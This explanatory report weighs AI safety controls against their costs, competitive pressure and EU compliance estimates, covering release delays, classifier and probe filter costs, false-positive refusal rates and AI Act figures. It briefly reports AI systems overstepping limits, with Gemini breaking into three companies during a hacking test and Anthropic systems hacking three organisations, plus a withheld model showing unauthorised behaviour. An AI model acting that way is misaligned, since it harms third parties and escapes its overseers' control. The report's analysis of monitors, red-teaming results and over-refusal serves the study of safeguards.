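# Weighing the case against an AI safety control: cost, competitive disadvantage and divided regulation

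## The decision, who makes it, and what weighing it fairly requires

A safety control is any measure a company takes to reduce the harm an AI system might do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups the common ones by how they work. Some keep dangerous knowledge out of a model or train the model to refuse harmful requests. Others monitor for misuse as it happens, limit who can use the system, or help governments and other outsiders defend themselves. Companies usually combine several, since none works every time. Controls also take money or time, or make the system less useful, and companies regularly reject, postpone or weaken them for these reasons, sometimes rightly.

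The most familiar example is a filter on a model's answers. The company runs a second program, called a classifier, alongside the model to check requests and draft answers and block those that look dangerous, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. The classifier uses computing power on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and it occasionally blocks a legitimate question, such as one from a chemistry student.

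In an outside audit, people who do not work for the company formally review how a model performs or whether the company follows the standards and procedures that apply to it. The audit takes staff time and requires the company to show outsiders things it would rather keep private. Auditors' access varies. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to place evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as an employee.

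Delaying a model is also a safety control. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. The company had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), published by the Associated Press, reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". On 30 November Anthropic announced two delays. It put off the general release of some new models, and it moved the start of training for its next one from November to January, a six-week delay that Amodei may extend. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay to a release, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to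 improve safety* applied the six weeks to training. Anyone estimating the cost of a delay needs to know which kind it is, because a finished model could be earning money now, while postponing a training run delays income that is further away.

The evaluation group METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve companies with published safety policies as of December 2025. Under certain conditions, nine of them have promised to halt a release and eight have promised to halt development.

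### Developers and deployers

A developer is a company that trains an AI model, and a frontier developer trains the most capable ones. A deployer is an organisation that uses another company's AI system in its own work or product, such as a bank, a hospital, or a travel agency with a chatbot. Only the developer can choose what goes into the training data or whether to release the model, but a deployer can add its own filter, monitor its users, or decide not to use the system for certain jobs.

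Their incentives differ as well. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds a model of one developer that sells access to several competing firms, with travel agencies as the running example. The developer moves first and chooses how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains over its fee, adds whatever further safety training it wants, and competes for customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the developer's does not. In symbols, the developer's profit is

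access fees − cost of running the model − its own safety spending,

with no term for accidents, whereas each agency subtracts the cost of accidents from its own profit. The developer gains from safety only so far as a safer model lets it charge more. Tsoy finds that it may therefore spend too little, judged either by the industry's total profit or by the welfare of the market. The agencies generally err the other way. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so competition pushes them all to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

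So competition does not always reduce safety, at least where accidents hurt the firm that has them. Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model, and the result has little bearing on harms to people who are neither buyer nor seller.

### Three reasons, each a claim of fact

Companies that reject a control tend to say that it costs too much, that rivals will gain by not adopting it, or that the rules differ from place to place. Each of these is a factual claim that can be checked, though people often treat it as an expression of attitude and respond in kind.

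"Too expensive" means that the control takes computing power or staff time, or causes delay. The company can measure these and compare them with its existing use of resources and time. "Rivals will gain" is a prediction that customers will leave, or that a competitor will reach the market first and keep its lead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, accept that this can happen, and give the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and loses market share to a less cautious one. The example shows how a company could lose customers, but not how many would leave or for how long, and the number may be very small.

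In the essay announcing delays that would slow Anthropic by six weeks, Amodei also called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Evidently he thinks competition from rivals is a strong enough reason to reject a full stop but not a short delay. Judging how long a delay can be before that competition outweighs the case for it requires evidence about the rivals.

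The complaint about divided rules can be broken down in the same way. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its signatories define measurable tiers of risk. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company could probably satisfy much of both requirements with one document. Divided rules add cost only where one document or one product can't satisfy both.

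### One example with two companies

The argument about rivals rests on an idea from economics, the collective action problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, define it as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that not cooperating is in its own interest.

Suppose companies A and B have similar models ready, and each can either test for six more weeks or release immediately. The profits below are invented and in arbitrary units, with A's listed first.

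| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| A releases at once | 12, 3 | 6, 6 |

If B tests, A makes 12 by releasing at once and 10 by testing. If B releases at once, A makes 6 by doing the same and 3 by testing. A earns more by skipping the tests whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release at once and make 6 each, because accidents and lost trust reduce their profits, when they could have made 10 each by testing. This can happen even if neither company is reckless. A's problem is with unilateral adoption, which means taking on a control without any assurance that competitors will do the same. OpenAI raised a version of this worry in its own safety policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. The policy says that a rival that releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards raises the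 risk for everybody and limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. It adds that OpenAI would still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The conclusion depends on the numbers, though. If the payoff for jumping ahead falls from 12 to 9, A prefers to test as long as it expects B to test (10 against 9), so it needs only some assurance about B. If the payoff for coming late also rises, say from 3 to 7, testing is better for A whatever B does, and there is no collective action problem left. Only the commercial value of six weeks changes between these versions, while the danger of the models stays the same.

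Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the value of being first is uncertain. The first company into a market can lock in users and scarce talent, but later ones can copy its research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think entering later is often better. Askell and colleagues say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn assume a very large prize for the winner in their formal model of such a race, and find that more competitors make it riskier, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

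A company's loss is not necessarily the public's loss, either. A price war has the same structure as the table, but it benefits customers. The race to skip testing is different because accidents also harm people outside the competing companies. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also want to reach the market quickly, do not race to the bottom in this way. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make those companies pay for their safety failures. Such penalties would change the numbers in the table.

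### Why the evidence is lopsided

A company that adopts a control bears the costs immediately and records them in its accounts. The benefit is harm that doesn't happen, often to other people, and the accounts don't show it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault, which could have endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers. Bengio and colleagues point to the victims of AI-generated intimate images, who suffer harm that the product's price doesn't reflect.

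The companies also hold much of the information about harms. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May 2026 during a test of its hacking abilities, and Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic learned that its own systems had hacked three organisations when its staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs, which no outsider could have done. Outsiders also can't easily see what a filter costs to run. The developer therefore holds most of the evidence on both sides, and when it argues against a control, it has an obvious reason to present the evidence about cost.

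The imbalance does not always favour the company. An advocate of a control can describe a terrible event that has not occurred and credit the control for preventing it. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on how well current risk management practices work in the real world remains limited, partly because there is little incident reporting. Some of a control's costs are also as hard to see as its benefits. The Frontier Model Forum notes that material about dangerous pathogens also helps models assist with vaccine development, so a developer that removes all of it harms medicine in a way that will never be recorded as an incident. Where customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, companies gain part of the benefit themselves through fewer lawsuits and a better reputation, but customers often cannot tell with AI systems.

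### Five requirements of fair weighing

Weighing a control fairly under these conditions requires naming the baseline, counting only the added cost, holding costs and benefits to the same standard of proof, and saying who bears the costs, who gets the benefits and who made the estimate.

The baseline is what the company would do without the control. Government economists have long worked this way. The EPA (2017), the US environmental regulator, defines a baseline as "the best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation or policy action". The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, graded the analyses that US agencies wrote for 72 rules between 2008 and 2010, and they averaged 2.4 out of 5 on the baseline question. Four rules scored zero, and fifteen more asserted a baseline without evidence. The agencies had written instructions in a White House document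 called Circular A-4. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts that the budget office withdrew a 2023 revision in February 2025, which put the 2003 text back in force. If trained analysts with written instructions do this badly, a company's quick estimate deserves a second look.

Only costs beyond the baseline count against the control. Anthropic is moving well over 100 technical staff towards security, alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and monitoring. It would pay their salaries anyway, so the added loss is the model-building they would otherwise have done. Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A careful company would have fixed some of these anyway, so those fixes belong in the baseline.

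Both sides must meet the same standard of proof. A company that demands evidence of an attack its filter has stopped should be ready to name customers the filter has lost. An advocate who relies on a catastrophe scenario cannot dismiss the company's sales forecast merely because it is a forecast. The break-ins of 2026 carry considerable weight because they are observed events, but they do not show that any particular control would have prevented them. The shared standard need not be high. There will never be a long record of rare and severe harms to consult, and Bengio and colleagues warn that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed, while acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

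A single total of a control's benefits and harms doesn't show who gains and who loses. With a filter, the developer pays for the computing power, users lose answers when their harmless questions are blocked, and most of the benefit goes to people who might have been attacked and don't know they were protected. A control can easily be worth having for society and still lose the company money. The company's objection is then correct, and the discussion should turn to who ought to pay.

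The source of an estimate matters because nearly everyone who makes one has a stake in it. Developers fund the research on their own safeguards, and auditors sell audits. Even a company's call for regulation may be partly self-interested, since, as Bueno de Mesquita observes, common rules relieve each firm of the pressure to cut safety to keep up. These interests don't make an estimate false, and they can push it up or down. When Amodei called Anthropic's delays "costly", the company had been on the stock market for eleven days. Investors would prefer a small cost, but hearing that it was large might reassure a public worried about AI. The Scripps News account gives no figure for the cost.

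## Measuring what a safeguard costs to run

Anthropic has published the costs of one of its filters twice, for versions about a year apart, which makes it a useful example. The filter is meant to stop Claude models from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For the version described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution, and had an AI model generate example conversations from it. They then trained smaller models on those examples to screen what users send and what Claude answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which does the same job for far less money.

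The baseline for measuring a filter's cost is the same model answering the same requests without it. The filter uses extra computing power and staff hours, and it adds waiting time. The harmless requests it blocks and the work people would have done with the answers also count, though neither appears on an invoice.

### Computing power

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it is a large and continuing expense for any company with many users. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the filter adds 23.7% to inference costs. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, counted the tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge by), and multiplied by Anthropic's public price for each model.

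The average exchange had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. The filter has to process all of them, so roughly 97% of the tokens it handles are input. The estimate relies on list prices, which include profit, so if Anthropic earns a different margin on its small models than on its large ones, the filter's true share of computing will differ too. The estimate also assumes efficient software. It is probably good enough for a decision, but the method is not precise enough to justify a decimal place.

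The later savings came mostly from reusing computation the guarded model had already done. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A probe is a small formula, trained on examples, that uses those numbers to estimate whether the text is dangerous. Only the formula itself requires extra computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compares probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. It estimates that a probe needs 0.1% as much computing as the guarded model, while a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size needs 25%. The probe figure is illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the real architecture secret.

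A cheap probe makes more mistakes than a big classifier. In their tests the better probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. So the researchers put the two together in stages. The probe checks everything, and a stronger classifier checks only what the probe finds suspicious. The cost is then

cost per request = cost of the cheap check + share passed on × cost of the strong check.

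Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first used a small separate model for the cheap check. It cost about a third as much as the strong check and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. If the strong check costs 1, the average request cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the cheap check made up 77% of that. They then replaced the small model with a probe, which costs almost nothing and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The average cost fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of what it had been.

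The design works because a suspicious result at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the developer can make the probe oversensitive without annoying many users. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so a weighted average of their scores catches more than either alone.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report a 40-fold cut in computing for their final system, compared with an experimental one that used 50% more than the previous generation. Compared with the previous generation, the overhead fell about 29-fold, from 100 to 3.5 on a relative scale. Probes account for only part of that reduction, because a newer classifier model and better software had already cut the computing needed for the strong check by a factor of three. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final overhead at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude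 Opus 4, one of its more expensive models. The same filter would probably add a larger percentage on a cheaper model.

A filter that costs less to run is an improvement only if it still catches as much. In red teaming, outsiders tried to defeat both generations of the filter for prize money. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. At the old rate they would have found three or four in the new system, so the apparent improvement could be luck, but nothing suggests that protection got worse.

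Google DeepMind separately reached a similar result in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper notes that checking every request with a model as capable as the one being guarded could double the cost. A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized model, did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the price. Google now uses such probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper also reports that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, and that its methods did not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

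OpenAI's safeguards have used much more computing, at least at times. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool that reasons through a written safety policy before judging content. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing. OpenAI says it often begins a launch with stricter policies and a lot of computing, then adjusts as it learns what the real risks are. Anthropic's 23.7% is an increase over the baseline. Measured the same way, OpenAI's 16% of the total is an increase of about 19%.

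### Delay

Published work covers delay in much less detail and gives no figures in seconds. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explain that a small classifier can examine the user's request while the main model processes it, so the user need not wait any longer for the first word. A two-stage filter adds a wait only for the few requests that go to the second stage. Checking the answer without adding delay is harder because a separate classifier always runs at least one step behind the text, although a probe can keep pace with it.

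OpenAI sometimes lets the answer go ahead while a slower check runs, and steps in if the check finds something. The user sees no delay, but may see part of an answer that the check would have stopped. A company that rejects a filter because it is slow should be able to show response times with the filter on and off, including the slowest few percent, since an average would hide long waits for a few users.

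### False positives

Sharma and colleagues ran the 2025 filter on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the rise was not statistically significant. The 2026 system flagged 0.05% of traffic, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop.

The two figures measure different things. The 0.38 is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, counted in conversations, for a filter that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of queries that a broader filter flagged on a newer model over one month. This filter ran in shadow deployment, checking real traffic without acting on what it found. Both figures include any requests that deserved blocking, though these are presumably few.

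Two better comparisons give different results. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt the older design, set it to refuse about 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that it refused 0.073% of real traffic. The newer design's 0.050% is about a third lower. So most of the apparent gain came from the developer's choice of threshold, and anyone can cut refusals that way by letting more through. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the wider range of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. Measured from that number, the fall is larger than Anthropic claimed.

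An average over all traffic also hides which users are most affected. The 2025 filter wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a standard exam-style test and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, on top of the 3.6% that the model had already declined by itself. A chemist might run into the filter every week, while someone who asks Claude about recipes and holidays will probably never notice it. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors, which suggests the problem will shrink, but the probe in the 2026 work flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

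The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per request or per task, especially for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in one task and the filter wrongly stops 0.05% of requests. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them hits the task is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Real errors probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower the figure. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a rate per request does not determine the rate per task. In one of Gao's tests on agents, thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave rates between 18.7% and 20.0%. A developer selling agents should measure how many tasks are interrupted.

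### What the versions cost at scale

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company spends $10 billion a year on inference without any filter and handles a billion requests a day. The middle row shows the two-stage system with a small model as its first stage, before the probe replaced that model. Its overhead is a converted figure that assumes the older design had the 23.7% overhead reported in 2025.

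| Version | Extra computing | Cost per year | Share refused | Requests refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 filter | 23.7% | $2.37 billion | 0.38% | 3.8 million |
| Two stages, small model first | about 6.6% | $660 million | 0.036% | 360,000 |
| Two stages, probe first (2026) | about 1% | $100 million | 0.05% | 500,000 |

An executive could reasonably refuse to adopt the filter at $2.37 billion a year, but refusing at $100 million would be hard to defend on cost alone if the filter does what its makers say. The refused requests still number half a million a day, and a company should not dismiss them because the percentage is small.

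The last two rows also show that moving to the probe saves about $560 million a year but refuses 140,000 more requests a day, or about 51 million a year. That is a saving of roughly $11 for each additional refusal. The cheaper version is the better choice unless a wrongly refused request does more than $11 of damage on average, which seems unlikely for chat but quite possible for an agent halfway through a day's work. The $11 is rough because the two refusal rates, 0.036% and 0.05%, were measured in different periods and on different Claude models.

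### Staff time and displaced work

Some monitors send suspicious cases to a person. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a paper on finding the internal features that drive a model's behaviour, gives an example of such a monitor at a company that drafts replies to customers. It assumes that a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm costs 42 cents of a senior employee's time. That covers one minute at $25 an hour, which is quick for anything difficult. With false alarms at 42 cents, the paper finds that its best monitor is worth having as long as a missed error costs more than five cents.

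If the invented company paid people to review every refusal at that price, the reviews would cost about $580 million a year with the 2025 filter and about $77 million with the 2026 version. For the newer filter, that is nearly as much as the computing costs. Neither Anthropic paper gives a figure for human review, so a company that plans to use it has to add its own estimate.

Building and testing the filter also takes staff time. The 2025 red-teaming programme paid outsiders $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours. That is cheap, at about $20 an hour, but it leaves out Anthropic's own staff. The 2026 paper has 29 authors. Even if each had worked on it for a year at $1 million, the invented company would recover the $29 million in under five days, because the new filter saves it more than $6 million a day.

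A small developer spending $10 million a year on inference would save $2.3 million a year from the same improvement, so it would take nearly thirteen years to recover the $29 million. Small companies can therefore have a stronger cost objection than large ones, unless they can use a filter someone else has built. OpenAI released its gpt-oss-safeguard models free for anyone to use, which removes much of the development cost, although OpenAI says they take a lot of time and computing to run.

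Displaced work is the hardest loss to put a price on. A person who gets no answer may rephrase the question, look elsewhere, or give up. Some filters reduce the loss by passing the request to a weaker model, but the difference between the two models' answers can still be large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which hands some topics to an older model, the score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Those questions come from the fields the safeguards cover, so the drop is weak evidence about ordinary use. A developer could measure displaced work directly by sampling blocked requests, answering them with the filter off in a controlled setting, and having people judge what the user lost.

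### Does the cost always fall?

The prototype that Sharma and colleagues first gave to red teamers refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which would be 440 million requests a day at the invented company. That prototype was unusable, but the next version was usable and the one after that was cheap to run. A cost measured on a first version can therefore greatly overstate the lasting cost, and a company that rejects a control because of such a figure should look again after a year.

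The pattern repeated with Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic set the model's safeguards conservatively at its June launch and said they took effect in less than 5% of sessions. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related handovers to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a promise of roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions for some users with the next update. But the cheap 2026 filter already existed when Fable 5 came out, and the more capable model still brought a new round of false positives. A developer that releases a new model every few months may spend much of its time in the early phase, when false positives are most common.

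These figures are also subject to selection bias, because almost all of them come from the companies that built the filters, and developers like to publish the safeguards that got cheaper. Filters got cheaper partly because they are software whose first versions did a great deal of unnecessary computing. Controls that consist mainly of people's time don't have that waste to remove.

A minute of human review costs about what it did last year, so the total cost falls only if a better filter sends reviewers fewer cases. Weight security, which means protecting the numbers that make up a trained model from theft, is probably similar. It needs guards, special hardware and restrictions that slow down the company's own researchers, and more capable models are more worth stealing. Developers publish very little about what weight security costs, so claims that the cost is rising or falling are mostly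 guesswork.

Testing a model before release has not clearly become cheaper either. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of any given level of AI performance has fallen dramatically, while the cost of running standard benchmark tests has stayed flat or risen. The newest models are larger and generate much longer reasoning before answering, and testers pay for every token. Running one widely used programming test on some models now costs thousands of dollars, which is negligible for a frontier developer but significant for a university group.

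### Testing as a share of training

Those who favour mandatory testing often compare its cost with the cost of training a model. In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, Wilson (2024) estimated that a good set of pre-release tests would cost about $235,000. That was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million Google spent training Gemini and 0.3% of the $78 million for GPT-4. Wilson, who worked for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, acknowledged that the estimate might be off by a significant factor but argued that the conclusion would still hold.

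Newer estimates of both safeguard and training costs are higher. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives rough figures for outside audits, with what it calls very high uncertainty. A basic audit lasting weeks or a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous access with specialised technical checks several million a year. Automation could lower these costs, but according to the paper, rising stakes may cancel the saving. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of whether countries can build their own frontier AI, cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a 2026 training programme and more than $1 billion for a single run by 2027.

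The basic audit costs about 0.1% of a $500 million training budget, the deeper one 0.2%, and continuous checking, at $5 million a year, 1%. So a frontier developer cannot plausibly object that the auditor's fee is too high. For a company that spends $5 million on training, the basic audit alone costs 6% to 12% of the budget, so the objection deserves consideration.

However, measuring testing as a percentage of training cost makes it look cheaper every year because training gets more expensive, even if testing itself costs the same or more. The percentage also leaves out the cost of delay. If a finished model waits six weeks for testing, the company loses six weeks of whatever that model would have earned beyond the one already on sale, which can easily exceed any of the fees in this comparison. Developers who object to long testing usually mean this delay, so the percentage doesn't address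 their objection.

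## Estimating what it costs to comply with a rule

A company that adopts a filter by choice pays for the filter. If a law requires the filter, the company must also prove that it has one, which takes documents, meetings and sometimes an outside inspector. Compliance cost covers both. Governments usually estimate it before the law applies, when no company has paid it yet, and people on each side of the debate then quote whichever part of the estimate suits them. This happened with the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. Many of the quoted figures for its cost come from one 2021 study.

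### The standard cost model

Officials in the Netherlands devised the standard cost model, and almost all EU countries have adopted it. In its simplest form it is a multiplication:

total cost = hours per task × hourly wage × number of firms × times per year

Analysts then add the cost of whatever the firm has to buy and subtract the cost of whatever it would have done without the rule. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) applied a German version of the model to the planned AI Act. The German version includes tables of standard times for reading a rule, filling in a form or holding a meeting, at several levels of difficulty. The team priced every hour at €32, the EU average wage in information and communication. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had ordered the study from the Centre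 for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies.

Take an employer that buys one AI system to rank job applicants. The AI Act treats this use as high-risk, and the employer, as the deployer, needs a person who watches the system and can overrule it. Renda and colleagues allow 10 hours for finding that person, 9 for upgrading software and 8 for training, or 27 hours in all. They add €500 for software and a tenth of a data scientist's working year:

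27 hours × €32 + €500 + €6,400 = €7,764

If 1,000 employers each did this once a year, the total would be about €7.8 million.

The salary makes up 82% of the employer's cost and does not depend on how many people apply. It covers a tenth of a working year, or about 195 hours, which leaves a little over two minutes for each of 5,000 applicants. Spending five minutes on each would take about 417 hours and cost €13,300 at the same wage. The wage is also doubtful. Companies consulted for the study thought €32 an hour too low, though the team replied that these companies came from richer countries. Doubling the wage raises the employer's cost to about €15,000. But an employer whose recruiters already check half of what the new reviewer would should count only €3,200 of the salary, which brings the original figure down to €4,564. In the second year, the employer need not hire or buy software again.

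All of these answers are reasonable, and they range from about €4,600 to €15,000. The model is useful mainly because readers can see and replace every assumption, which they can't do when someone quotes only the answer.

### How 17% became 4%

Renda and colleagues did the same calculation for all five requirements the Commission was considering, which concerned training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. They estimated 343 hours of work, plus €12,800 for extra staff and €5,500 for purchases, mostly security testing. The total was €29,277 a year for one system, or 17% of €170,000, their figure for the cost of developing a typical system.

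The €170,000 came from price guides on commercial websites, and the study also cites a range from €5,000 to €250,000. The team considered the exact value unimportant because it had asked experts to judge the costs as a share of development spending. That works only if compliance costs rise in proportion to the price of the system. Some do, but learning what a rule requires takes about as long for a cheap system as for an expensive one. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the compliance cost of general-purpose models, the large ones behind chatbots, at 0.07% to 1.34% of the cost of building them. It used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation. The two results do not conflict because the obligations were different, but 17% is not a suitable estimate for a model that cost hundreds of millions.

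The 17% figure is also for a firm that starts with no records, no security tests and nobody watching the system. Renda and colleagues acknowledged this and estimated that existing practice would cut the cost by about 36% by 2025, to €18,629 or 11%. That correction is mostly guesswork. The team assumed that IT companies already did half of the required work and other industries a smaller share, depending on how much data they used, and that most would largely catch up. The study's conclusion states "roughly 17%" without mentioning the deduction, and the legal news service DataGuidance repeated the figure in its headline, *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*.

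The European Commission used the study in its official impact assessment and arrived at a much lower estimate. It counted only three of the five requirements towards the supplier's cost, leaving out robustness and accuracy because companies that follow normal good practice test for these anyway, and human oversight because the deployer pays for it. The three it counted cost €10,780, and it deducted about a third of that for existing practice.

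| Estimate for one system | Requirements counted | Cost | Share of €170,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues, nothing in place | five | €29,277 | 17% |
| Renda and colleagues, existing practice deducted | five | €18,629 | 11% |
| Commission, nothing deducted | three | €10,780 | 6% |
| Commission, existing practice deducted | three | €6,000–7,000 | 3.5–4.1% |

The Commission rounded the last share up to "4-5%". It added €3,000 to €7,500 for systems that need an outside body to check their documents.

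Leaving robustness testing out of the estimate makes sense for a careful company, which would do the testing without the law. A careless company would have to pay the €10,733, and a safety law exists largely to make such companies test. If the Commission leaves this cost out, it can't also count the accidents that the extra testing prevents as a benefit of the law.

More importantly, the Commission left human oversight out of its total for the whole economy, although it estimated that cost at €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives the total as €100 million to €500 million by 2025. If a supplier sells the same hiring tool to twenty employers, the supplier spends €6,000 or €7,000 on compliance, and the employers together spend about €155,000 a year on oversight. The published total includes only the supplier's spending.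 The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments, initially gave this one a negative opinion.

### Where €400,000 came from

The other famous number concerns the quality management system, a set of written procedures for building, checking and correcting a product, which an outside body audits. Renda and colleagues took their figures from two interviews with a health software specialist at Philips, who described a firm of 100 people bringing one medical device to market. When they showed the estimates to a workshop, six of the eleven survey respondents found them the most realistic.

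A firm with no quality system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and get its first product through, and then €71,400 a year. The top of that range plus one year's upkeep is €401,450. A firm that already had a quality system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 at the start. The study gives this firm the same yearly cost of €71,400, although its text says that such a firm already employs the person who accounts for €62,400 of it. On that reasoning, the firm's yearly cost is the €9,000 audit. The study also swaps the column headings for firms with and without a quality system.

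Most of the €400,000 pays for things the firm can use again. Each additional product costs €13,000 to €37,500 to document and review. A firm with two products therefore pays at most about €220,000 per product in the first year, and the average keeps falling as the firm adds products.

The estimate is too low in other respects because it leaves out legal fees, which ran from €250 to €1,600 an hour in the team's survey, and the sales a firm loses while it waits for certification. Small firms rely on outside lawyers more than large ones do. For a start-up with no quality system and one high-risk product, €400,000 is a reasonable figure for a bad case.

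### The €31 billion total

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank connected with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, published a much larger estimate. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) concluded that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

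The higher of Renda and colleagues' two forecasts of European AI spending, about €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, reproduces the €31 billion. The study's 17% is 17.22% before rounding, and that share of €182 billion is €31.3 billion. This total assumes that every AI system in Europe is high-risk and that no firm already does any of the required work. The study assumed that 10% of systems were high-risk. With that share and the deduction for existing practice, the five-year total is €2.4 billion, or about €1 billion with the lower spending forecast. All three totals use the same hours and wages.

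CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) made both objections in September and called the larger figure grossly exaggerated. CEPS was defending its own work, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The paper also disputed Mueller's claim that about 35% of the economy counted as high-risk, because the law covers particular uses, such as grading students, not whole industries. Even if 35% were right, deducting the cost of existing practice would bring the total to about €8.5 billion, roughly a quarter of the published figure.

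Mueller had a better case on the quality system. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), he explains that his figure for small firms included it. Commission staff replied that counting it would be "misleading", because most companies making AI systems already had one. The impact assessment gives little evidence for this. It reasonably argues that makers of products that already need outside certification have quality systems, but it only presumes that sellers of facial recognition have them too. Interviews for the CEPS study suggest otherwise for some firms, since many software companies had to certify a quality system for the first time when the EU tightened its medical device rules. Mueller was also right that the result depended heavily on how many systems the final law would cover, which nobody knew in 2021.

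The Center's publicity gave higher costs than the study it drew on. Its press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, gave "up to €400,000" as the cost to a typical small or mid-sized firm that deploys a high-risk system. The draft law does not require deployers to have a quality management system, and the comparable figure for them in the study is €7,764, about one-fiftieth as much. Tech Monitor reported that the Center had also applied the €400,000 to firms of up to 50 employees, and that a Commission official called this false. The study's estimate for a firm of 50 with no quality management system is €216,000 to €319,000.

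Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (August 2021) was the most useful reply because it criticised both sides. It points out that the Commission's assessment and the study behind it are separate sources. The Commission chose to leave out some of the study's cost categories, and the Center missed the difference between the documents. Any reference to 17% as "the Commission's estimate" is therefore suspect, because the Commission's own figure was 4–5%.

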